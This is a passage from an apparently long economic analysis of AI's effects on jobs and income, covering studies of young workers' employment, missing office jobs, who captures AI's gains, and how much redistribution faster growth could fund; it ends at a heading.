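Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates are struggling. AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic damaged students' education, the adjusted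 figure is closer to the truth.

The timing is ambiguous too. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, and their relative position has worsened since mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Of the decline of about 30 points, 13 reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came after November 2022, by which time a return to normal should have been complete.

The 19 per cent figure also shouldn't be applied to the whole country, because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 per cent in the payroll data but only 2 per cent in a large government survey, which was within the margin of error. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. AI probably explains some of the gap, but on this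 evidence it could be a small part or most of it.

### The Danish evidence

An occupation's exposure shows what AI could do there, not whether workers use it. To find out who does, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They then linked the answers to official monthly records and compared how chatbot users and non-users fared before and after ChatGPT appeared.

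They found no difference in earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent in either direction. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. Most users said they spent the saved time on other work tasks. If they were more productive, that had not raised their pay by the end of 2024.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This is a serious objection to blaming AI, because if chatbots were replacing junior staff, the workplaces that used them most should have cut junior hiring most.

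Comparing hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at firms that don't is not conclusive, because AI can reduce hiring at both. Suppose small businesses start writing their own advertisements with a chatbot instead of paying a marketing agency. Every agency loses work, whether or not its own staff use AI, so comparing agencies would not reveal the loss. Employers may also hold back on hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon.

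### Why the studies disagree

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reached almost the opposite result from the payroll study. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared 321 American occupations by how much people used Claude for the work. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in high-use occupations, but employment did not change. The lowest-paid quarter lost the most, while top earners had no significant loss. They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

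| Study | Workers covered | Comparison | Employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls, to June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25; no comparable gap for experienced workers | Little difference in base pay |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, to December 2024 | People and workplaces that did and did not adopt chatbots | No difference | No average effect above 2% |
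| Edlich and Slok | 321 US occupations, 2015–2025 | Occupations with high and low use of Claude | No effect found | Slower growth, especially for low earners |

Some of the disagreement comes from which workers each study can distinguish. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so a fall in their hiring could easily go unnoticed in Edlich and Slok's occupation-wide totals. The two American studies' findings on pay are closer than they look. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower pay growth in exposed jobs among people who stayed with one employer, but the difference was much smaller. An occupation's average pay can also fall because its mix of workers changes, even if nobody takes a pay cut.

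The Danish and American data show the same decline among young workers. The studies disagree about its cause, mainly because one compares occupations and the other compares adopters of AI with non-adopters. The Danish data end before AI could complete long tasks by itself, but this matters less than it might seem to, because roughly two-thirds of the gap in the American payroll data had already opened by 2024. Employment law is not an obvious explanation either, since hiring and firing are about as easy in Denmark as in the United States.

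Other research mostly supports the view that hiring has changed more than layoffs. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* reports that Anthropic's researchers found slower hiring of young people into some exposed roles and little effect on unemployment. Revelio Labs' *AI drives a wedge between junior and senior hiring* (2025) links each 10-point increase in exposure to an 11 per cent fall in advertised demand for entry-level staff and a 7 per cent rise for more senior staff. Advertisements are weaker evidence than payrolls, because employers do not fill every job they advertise. One exception to the overall pattern, a study of California cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed work.

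### What the national figures add

#### Missing office jobs

The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in late 2026, but would have had 33.4 million if the number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports this estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs, which the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US published in November. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so the other 800,000 or so missing jobs were never created. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

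The estimate depends heavily on the trend line. If the line is 1 per cent too high, the number of missing jobs falls by more than a fifth. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US themselves caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Office employment also peaked only five months after ChatGPT appeared, which is too soon for AI to have caused much of the initial fall. AI could still have helped prevent a recovery, since offices normally add jobs outside recessions, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). The 1.5 million figure measures a slump in office hiring, and nobody has worked out how much of it AI caused.

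Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on training and similar programmes, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. A large estimate helps RAISE US justify the training, though AI companies have little reason to want the blame.

#### Layoffs and new construction jobs

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The economists see the main effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

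Companies' explanations for job cuts are unreliable because they can overstate or understate AI's role. One chief executive may prefer to announce an AI strategy than to admit having hired too many people, while another may replace staff with software and never mention it. Some firms cut jobs to free up cash for investment in AI, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. An economist quoted by S&P Global (2025) suggested that such spending "might be displacing hiring" before AI can do the work. In that case, people would be losing jobs because of AI even though it had not automated any work.

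Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above their earlier trend. Subtracting the layoffs leaves a net gain of 111,000 jobs, but an electrician's job in Texas doesn't help a customer service worker in Ohio. The net figure also leaves out hiring that did not happen, and many construction jobs end when the building is finished.

#### Unemployment

Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). This is good evidence against mass unemployment so far, but weak evidence about how young graduates are doing. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a café counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work isn't counted in the unemployment rate. Immigration restrictions and retirements are also shrinking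 the workforce, according to an Indianapolis Business Journal headline. This can keep unemployment low even when firms hire few people.

#### Employees' share of national income

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. That put 2026 on course to be the first year in which their share was below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

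Very little of the fall in labor's share of income can yet be attributed to AI replacing workers. The share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and a boom in AI chip sales could lower it further by raising profits, even if no one lost a job.

Accounting also affects the figure. The national accounts now treat spending on software and research as investment, which raises measured profits but not measured pay. Gross income also includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips become obsolete quickly. As companies buy more of them, employees' share of gross income can fall even if owners have no more to spend.

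### People who were never hired

Someone who was never hired because of AI cannot point to a lost salary, as a worker replaced by software can, and usually cannot even show that AI was the reason.

Suppose a firm used to hire 100 of its 400 graduate applicants each year, and AI leads it to hire only 80. It now rejects 320 people, 300 of whom it would have rejected anyway, and neither the firm nor the applicants can tell who the other 20 are. If the job pays 10,000 a year more than an applicant's next-best option, those 20 people lose a total of 200,000 a year. Dividing that sum among everyone rejected would give each person 625, which is far too little for the 20, while the other 300 would be paid despite losing nothing because of AI. Paying everyone 10,000 would cost 3.2 million, or 16 times the loss. The firm's gains could easily exceed 200,000, and so pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, but still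 be too small to ensure that nobody is worse off.

Real cases are more complicated. If a firm never advertises a job, there is no list of applicants. The 20 people in the example would also take other jobs, and some people who would otherwise have had those jobs would lose out.

Most help for displaced workers depends on a previous job. Wage insurance is based on the previous wage, and American unemployment benefits generally require recent earnings. These schemes would mainly protect experienced workers, who have lost the least so far. Starting a career late can still be expensive. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 per cent less at first and took about ten years to catch up.

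These people are hard to find through surveys too. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey from the summer of 2026, in which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 per cent said yes, and 9 per cent said AI had helped them get a promotion or advance. Three per cent of American workers would be almost 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count of layoffs, so workers and companies attribute job losses very differently. Neither number includes people who were never hired.

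Poleg (2026), in *Are You Unhired or Unfired?*, used company accounts to estimate the missing jobs. He calculated that nine large software companies employed about 185,000 fewer people (about 16 per cent) at the end of 2025 than their revenue would have implied before 2020. But revenue can also grow because a company raises its prices, and the calculation doesn't show who missed out.

This complicates the crowding-out claim. If politicians rarely mention people who were never hired, talk of growth may have distracted them, but a simpler explanation is that these losses are hard to see. No factory has closed, no company has made an announcement, and the people affected may blame themselves or the economy rather than AI.

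One way around the problem is to help workers without identifying which ones AI has harmed. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. If employers had to compete for staff, young people whom AI had shut out of one field would have better choices elsewhere, though they might still earn less than in the career they wanted.

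### What experts expect next

Tawil divides experts into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. According to Tawil, the groups differ because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and businesses will adopt it, and about how many new jobs it will create and how soon.

People who are alarmed about AI expect it to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about ten years. They argue that it will soon manage most office tasks, employers will prefer it because it is cheap and can work at any hour, and displaced workers will find few new jobs. Expert judges in one test rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than human work 83 per cent of the time, on tasks that took professionals seven hours on average.

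People who take the patient view expect these changes to take several decades. They think AI still struggles with long, complicated projects, makes unpredictable mistakes, and is not much use until businesses reorganise around it. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time may save little labour if someone has to check all of its work to find the errors. In March 2026 they could point to the Remote Labor Index, a test using real freelance projects, on which the best AI matched human professionals only about 4 per cent of the time. By November Anthropic was reporting 41 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The patient view therefore now depends more on AI being unreliable and slowly adopted than on limits to what it can do. The Danish results fit this view well, since chatbots had spread widely by the end of 2024 without changing average pay.

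People excited about AI, like George, expect it to create more work than it destroys, especially in services that people want from other people. Shapero (2026), the chief operating officer of LinkedIn, says AI has already created 1.3 million new roles worldwide. He also says global hiring is about 20 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, a drop he blames mostly on the economy. Like George's totals, the 1.3 million figure does not show who got the jobs.

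Weak hiring of young people is consistent with more than one of these views. It could be the start of the collapse that the alarmed expect, or a slow adjustment that new kinds of work will eventually offset. A rise in job losses among experienced workers in exposed occupations would be much stronger evidence of a collapse, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had seen no sign of one by June 2026.

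## How much of the gain from AI goes to a few firms and their owners?

People who use AI gain consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid for it and what they did pay. Workers gain if AI raises their wages. Companies that sell AI gain profit, and their owners also gain when the shares rise in value.

| Way to gain | Form of the gain | Who was getting it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
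| Using AI | Consumer surplus | More than half of American adults under 65, in very unequal amounts |
| Working with AI | Higher wages | No clear average rise so far |
| Selling AI | Profit | Nvidia, which makes AI chips; OpenAI and Anthropic had operating losses |
| Owning AI companies | Capital gains | Founders, staff, early investors and people who own shares |

Wide access, which Altman and Pachocki recommend, benefits people as users of AI but need not benefit them as workers or shareholders. Suppose a bookkeeper uses a free chatbot that she would have paid $30 a month for, which makes her $360 a year better off. If her clients use the same chatbot and cut their orders by $5,000 a year, she is $4,640 a year worse off overall. Shares in AI companies could make up the difference, but she probably owns few or none. The poorer half of American households owned 1 per cent of publicly traded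 shares in 2023, and the richest 1 per cent owned 54 per cent, according to figures in Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If AI added $10 trillion to the value of those shares, the poorer half would gain about $1,500 per household and the richest 1 per cent about $4 million.

### What users gain

In a March 2026 survey, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users of AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum chosen at random for each person, from $1 to $500. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50, which comes to a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July because more people were using the tools, although the value per user had fallen slightly.

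Most users gain much less than the average. Half would give up AI for a month for $11.40 or less, so the half who value it least account for at most about 5 per cent of the total gain. How often people used AI mattered far more than their income, and having a degree made no clear difference, so the gains do not go mainly to the rich or highly educated.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers capture most of the welfare gains from these tools, because consumers worldwide paid only about $14.2 billion for them in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a similar comparison for 2024 by two of the same researchers, with a surplus of $97 billion against American revenue of $7 billion. But the $14.2 billion leaves out business customers, who provide much of the industry's income. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Businesses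 and their customers also have gains from AI that the survey does not count, so nobody knows how the total gain is divided.

The survey offers were also hypothetical, and 12 per cent of users refused even $500, so the true average could be lower or higher. Each person also imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A translator might demand a large sum because she could not keep up with her competitors without AI, even if she would have earned more if nobody had it. The survey would count her need to keep up as a benefit of AI.

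### Why innovators have usually kept little

The best historical reason not to worry about AI companies keeping the gains is William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that American innovators had kept only about 2.2 per cent of the social value of their innovations since the Second World War. The rest went to other people, mostly through lower prices.

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains his method. Nordhaus modelled how productivity gains divide between lower prices and higher profits, counting only profits above the normal return on investment. For American businesses outside farming, he estimated that innovators kept 7 per cent of the benefit in the first year. These extra profits then shrank by 20 per cent a year as patents expired, rivals copied the idea or something better came along. If the benefit to society lasts indefinitely, the share kept over the whole life of an innovation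 is roughly

share kept = a × r ÷ (r + d),

where a is the share kept in the first year, d is the rate at which the profits shrink, and r is the rate at which future gains are discounted. With a at 7 per cent, d at 20 per cent and r at 9 per cent, the result is 2.2 per cent. A company that kept half the benefit at first and lost only 10 per cent of its advantage a year would keep about 24 per cent.

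AI models seem to fit the low estimate better than the high one, because they become obsolete quickly and rivals soon match them. Feedbagel's *Measuring the AI Economy* summarises estimates that spending on computing for AI multiplied by over 2.4 a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality multiplied by over 21 a year. These figures imply that the cost of a given amount of AI work fell by almost 90 per cent a year.

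Customers can also switch easily. In the March survey, the average user had 2.6 AI products, and ChatGPT users valued AI about as much as users of its rivals did. OpenAI created the market in 2022, but by late 2026 Anthropic had won many business customers and Google was taking market share (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Amazon had just released its first open model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers, which limits how much a company can charge for a model that is only slightly better.

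Price cuts have not yet hurt revenue much at the frontier. Anthropic estimated that cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Nordhaus's average also covers industries as different as drugs, where strong patents let companies keep a large part of the gain, and weather forecasting, where they keep almost none. Even a small share of a very large gain can create enormous fortunes. If AI were worth $5 trillion a year to society, innovators keeping 2.2 per cent would receive $110 billion a year.

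Nordhaus measured what innovators kept, not what everyone in the supply chain kept. Trammell and Patel point out that the largest profits from a new technology have usually gone to people who owned something it needed. Computer chips are the clearest example of such a need in AI.

### How companies can lose money and be worth a trillion dollars

| Company | Quarterly revenue | Quarterly profit or loss | Valuation |
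|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion | Not compared here |
| Anthropic, to September 2026 | $17 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | $1.5 trillion at its share offering |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | About $12.5 billion, at November's rate | Operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest reported quarter | $1.25 trillion sought |

Nvidia sells the chips that most AI companies need. It made a net profit of 56 cents on every dollar of sales, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The figure for OpenAI's loss comes from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at the valuation in the table, according to 凤凰网科技. Forlini adds that it was struggling to do so, even after lowering its target.

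An operating loss describes one period, whereas a valuation reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Suppose a company will lose $10 billion a year for three years and then earn $30 billion a year indefinitely. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, the company is worth about $200 billion today, even though it is losing money. If they come to expect only $15 billion a year, its value falls to about $88 billion. This is why news that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing could cause a sharp fall in AI shares.

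Anthropic's operating loss also had temporary causes. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because it had borrowed money using notes that lenders can convert into shares. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accountants record the increase as a loss. A similar adjustment made up $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss over nine months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

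When OpenAI spends more on serving customers and developing models than it earns, investors are paying for part of what its users enjoy. They expect to get the money back later through growth, higher prices, advertising or lower costs. The consumer surplus of 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how users and owners will share the gains once the companies have to make a profit.

Investors could also be wrong. Nordhaus calculated that the rise of about $6 trillion in the value of American technology companies between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if they could keep 90 per cent of the benefits of their innovations. His own estimates justified a rise of only $400 billion, and the shares later crashed. Anthropic's valuation at its offering and the one OpenAI was seeking add up to $2.75 trillion. If that were 2.2 per cent of the total benefit, their innovations would be worth about $125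 trillion to society, roughly a year of world output. Unless the companies are overvalued, either AI will be extraordinarily valuable to everyone else, or investors expect these companies to keep a much larger share than earlier innovators did, or some of both.

Capital gains from AI have gone first to people who could invest early. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 by selling about 5 per cent of the company to the public. By early December the share price had risen 45 per cent, and most of that gain went to earlier owners, who still held most of the shares. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital grew from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Ordinary savers cannot usually buy shares in private companies directly, though they may own part of one through a listed company such as Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI.

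### Why a few firms could keep more this time

Developing the most advanced AI is very expensive. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. A small company can cheaply copy what last year's models could do, but very few companies can afford to compete for customers who want the best model.

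The cheaper models need chips and data centres too. Nvidia kept almost 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct costs of its products. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest cloud companies, which rent computers to other businesses, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre sales, more than half the total. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. Open models can drive down the price of AI software while increasing demand for the machines that run it, so they are a weaker check on Nvidia and the cloud companies than on OpenAI.

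Athey and Scott Morton show why an AI supplier's market power matters to displaced workers as well as to customers. Suppose a firm pays staff 100 to do a job that AI can do at a cost of 10. If AI suppliers compete, the fee falls towards 10, and the firm can cut its prices or expand. A single supplier could charge 99. The firm would still replace its staff to save 1, but its customers would gain almost nothing, and the workers would lose their jobs without getting cheaper goods in return. Regulators could cap the fee for each use, but the supplier might then charge more for access, which would keep small firms out. They find that regulating both fees and helping displaced workers into productive jobs can raise national welfare.

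Large firms can reduce labour's share of income even if no company cuts wages. Suppose one firm pays out 70 per cent of its revenue in wages and another pays 40 per cent. If they have equal sales, workers receive 55 per cent of the combined revenue. If the second firm's share of sales grows to 80 per cent, workers receive 46 per cent. David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz and colleagues found this pattern in American data in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). Labour's share fell most in industries where sales became more concentrated, mainly because sales shifted to firms that already spent less of their revenue on labour.

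Autor and his colleagues think many of these firms grew because they were more productive and customers could easily compare prices. Concentration can therefore result from competition, and breaking up an efficient firm could make its customers worse off. But a firm that won by being better may later keep its position by shutting out rivals.

#### What competition authorities found

Officials have found signs of this danger, though more in cloud computing and distribution than in AI models. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic gave the cloud companies rights to a share of revenue and some influence over the developers. The deals also required the developers, they said, to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that this could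 make it harder to switch providers, but they did not conclude that the deals were illegal.

In July 2025 an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and technical obstacles and fees discouraged customers from leaving.

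Companies that control popular apps can also decide which AI products people see. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's policy broke competition law.

### What if machines could do all the work?

Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case of full automation, in which machines are abundant and can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps even for high wages, but production would no longer depend on them. Nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings and software. They argue that without strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when the change happened, or to their heirs, and especially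 to those who saved the most.

The argument depends on how easily capital can replace labour. In the past they have mostly needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated more hammers, each hammer earned less and each pair of hands earned more. Economists measure how readily firms switch between capital and labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

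capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ),

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant. Suppose capital starts with 40 per cent of income, and the amount of capital per worker then quadruples. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 14 per cent. If σ is 2, it rises to 57 per cent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies which found that σ has been low in the United States, but they expect sufficiently advanced AI and robots to raise it above 1.

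Owning a home would not protect people much. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, and an ordinary house does not become more productive when robots improve. Rich people also tend to save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel argue that the falling return on capital used to limit how far this could increase inequality, and that full automation would remove that limit. They propose a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners cannot avoid it by investing elsewhere.

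Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's rising share of income need not approach 100 per cent. It would do so only if people's labour were worth nothing in every kind of work, or if capital grew faster than labour forever. Owners will add machines only while the return covers wear, obsolescence and the reward they want for waiting. If AI equipment loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent, new machines must produce at least 33 per cent of their value a year, however many already exist. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing workers but also makes last year's machines obsolete. If the return falls below 33 per cent, capital stops accumulating, perhaps with 70 or 80 per cent of income going to owners.

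Albrecht argues convincingly against the claim that labour's share must fall to almost zero, but the reply is much less reassuring about inequality. If owners received 70 per cent of income, most people's living standards relative to others would depend heavily on what they owned. A public wealth fund could spread ownership more widely.

His objection to the tax is more serious. If savers insist on 5 per cent after tax and the government takes half the return, machines must earn 10 per cent before tax. Savers will build fewer of them, and wages will fall as long as workers still use machines to produce things. This assumes that savers insist on the same return in the long run. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth, and more so under full automation than today, but they think slower growth would be worth accepting for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

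People might also go on paying for work because a human does it, as at a concert. If machines made everything else very cheap, such work could in theory take up most spending. Trammell doubts it will, arguing in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that people would also want to spend that money on land, weapons and other things that machines can't make plentiful or that people want more of than their rivals have. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are currently less than 0.6 per cent of American output. Even if that share grew enormously, a few stars might receive most of it.

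### Growth as an argument against breaking up large firms

Large technology companies often argue that their size serves the national interest. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In November 2024 the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, after the court had ruled that Google illegally monopolised online search. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, responded that the department's proposals would discourage the company's investment in AI and harm America's technological leadership.

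In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale. He cited AI as a reason for caution, chiefly because chatbots had brought Google new competition. He banned exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine or Gemini chatbot and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors.

The argument from investment is partly right, because a company with small revenues could not build the largest data centres. But AI is so expensive partly because Nvidia makes a high profit on each chip, so more competition among chipmakers could reduce the size a developer needs to be. More market power is also not always better for innovation. In a 2005 study of British companies, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found the most innovation at intermediate levels of competition. The argument from national strength is incomplete because a country may benefit from having the world's leading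 AI company, but that does not determine whether the gains reach its workers and customers or mainly its shareholders.

Britain offers some evidence that claims about growth can change what a government asks of its competition authority. In January 2025, while pressing regulators to support growth, the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) with an interim chair who had previously run Amazon's British business. In May it instructed the CMA to support growth and investment. But two months later the CMA's cloud inquiry criticised Amazon and Microsoft, and recommended that the authority consider using its new powers to regulate both companies' cloud businesses.

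## Could faster growth pay for compensating those who lose?

How much the winners from AI would have to pay to compensate the losers depends on how fast output grows, how far workers' share of it falls, and which workers lose. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, calculated in September 2026 that workers as a whole would need surprisingly little compensation. His arithmetic is sound, but workers' total income can hold steady while millions of them become poorer.

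### A smaller share of a larger economy

In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, Tabarrok multiplies output by the labour share to find workers' total income. He assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2 per cent a year and workers would receive 60 per cent of output. If AI raises growth to 5 per cent, output after ten years will be about 34 per cent higher than without AI. The labour share can then fall to about 45 per cent (60 divided by 1.34) before workers earn less in total than they would have without AI. At 10 per cent growth, output will be more than twice as high as without AI, and the share can fall to 28 per cent.

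If the share falls further, workers as a whole will need a transfer to make up the difference. As a percentage of output,

transfer = 60 × (1.02 ÷ (1 + g))^10 − labour share after ten years,

where g is the growth rate with AI. If the result is negative, no transfer is needed. Tabarrok applies this to three outlooks.

| Outlook | Growth a year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer to workers as a whole |
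|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks and adds little output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of output |
| AI also helps workers and creates new tasks | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of output |

The last row, loosely based on Amodei's forecasts, surprised Tabarrok most. In that scenario, workers would receive less than a quarter of national income, but a transfer of 5.3 per cent of output would raise their incomes to what they would have earned without AI.

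This works only if growth speeds up. If the labour share fell to 22.9 per cent while the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, the transfer would be about 31 per cent of output, far more than all US federal taxes now raise. Tabarrok himself says that redistribution would be very difficult if AI cut labour's share dramatically and growth stayed ordinary.

Timing matters too, because the formula covers only the tenth year. Suppose growth is 5 per cent and the labour share drops to 45 per cent in the first year. Workers would need a transfer of about 13 per cent of output that year, 7 per cent in the fifth year, and none by the tenth, when growth would have closed the gap. If the share instead fell steadily by 1.5 points a year, they would not need a transfer in any of the ten years.

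The starting share is also uncertain, because official statistics measure it in several ways. Fortune (2026) reported that one measure fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Starting from that figure would reduce the transfer in the most disruptive case from 5.3 to about 2 per cent of output, but only because workers would have less income to protect.

### Workers who lose when the total does not

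Tabarrok acknowledges that some occupations could suffer big losses even if total labour income held up. An example shows how large those losses could be. Suppose that in ten years output without AI would be 100, of which workers would earn 60. With AI, 5 per cent growth and a labour share of 45 per cent, they would still earn 60. But if one half of workers took 70 per cent of that 60, they would earn 42 and the other half would earn 18, when each half would have earned 30 without AI.

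The poorer half has lost 12, or 40 per cent of its income. Restoring that would take about 9 per cent of the economy's current output of 134. Tabarrok's formula gives a transfer of zero, because one group's gain cancels the other's loss. The economy also easily passes the Kaldor–Hicks test.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, reaches almost the same figure with a much more detailed model. The model divides workers into "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. It assumes that AI can do only cognitive tasks and that the workers it displaces must look for jobs, often in the other group. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, usually without a person's help, and no new tasks appear. Output is 32 per cent higher than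 it would have been without AI.

The table sets output without AI at 100. The split between the two groups of workers is approximate, calculated backwards from the paper's estimate of the transfer needed.

| Income of | Without AI | Extreme scenario | If owners pay cognitive workers 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | 40 | 73 | 61 |
| Cognitive occupations | 38 | 26 | 38 |
| Other occupations | 22 | 33 | 33 |
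| Total | 100 | 132 | 132 |

Total labour income barely changes, but pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31 per cent. Making up that loss would take about 9 per cent of output every year, roughly what the United States spends on public pensions and health insurance for older people (Social Security and Medicare). Owners could cover this with a little over a third of their extra income. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has made transfers on this scale in response to technological change.

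The 9 per cent estimate is too high in that it leaves out the good wages some displaced cognitive workers would earn in other occupations. But it also understates losses, because in the model an analyst who becomes an electrician immediately earns a full electrician's wage, whereas real workers who change occupation often take large pay cuts. Outcomes also vary within the cognitive group. Those who keep their jobs earn 11.5 per cent less than they would have without AI, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

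Who suffers depends on how quickly employers cut wages. If pay adjusts at once, cognitive wages fall by 42 per cent and few people lose their jobs. If pay adjusts very slowly, wages hold up but unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 24 per cent. Wage insurance would suit the first case better, and unemployment benefits the second.

The gains might also be too small to cover much beyond compensation. Korinek and colleagues describe a scenario with moderate AI progress, heavy automation, slow re-employment and a limited supply of new capital. Output is only 7 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 per cent of the gain. This is what Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" technologies would look like across a whole economy.

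#### Tabarrok's reply

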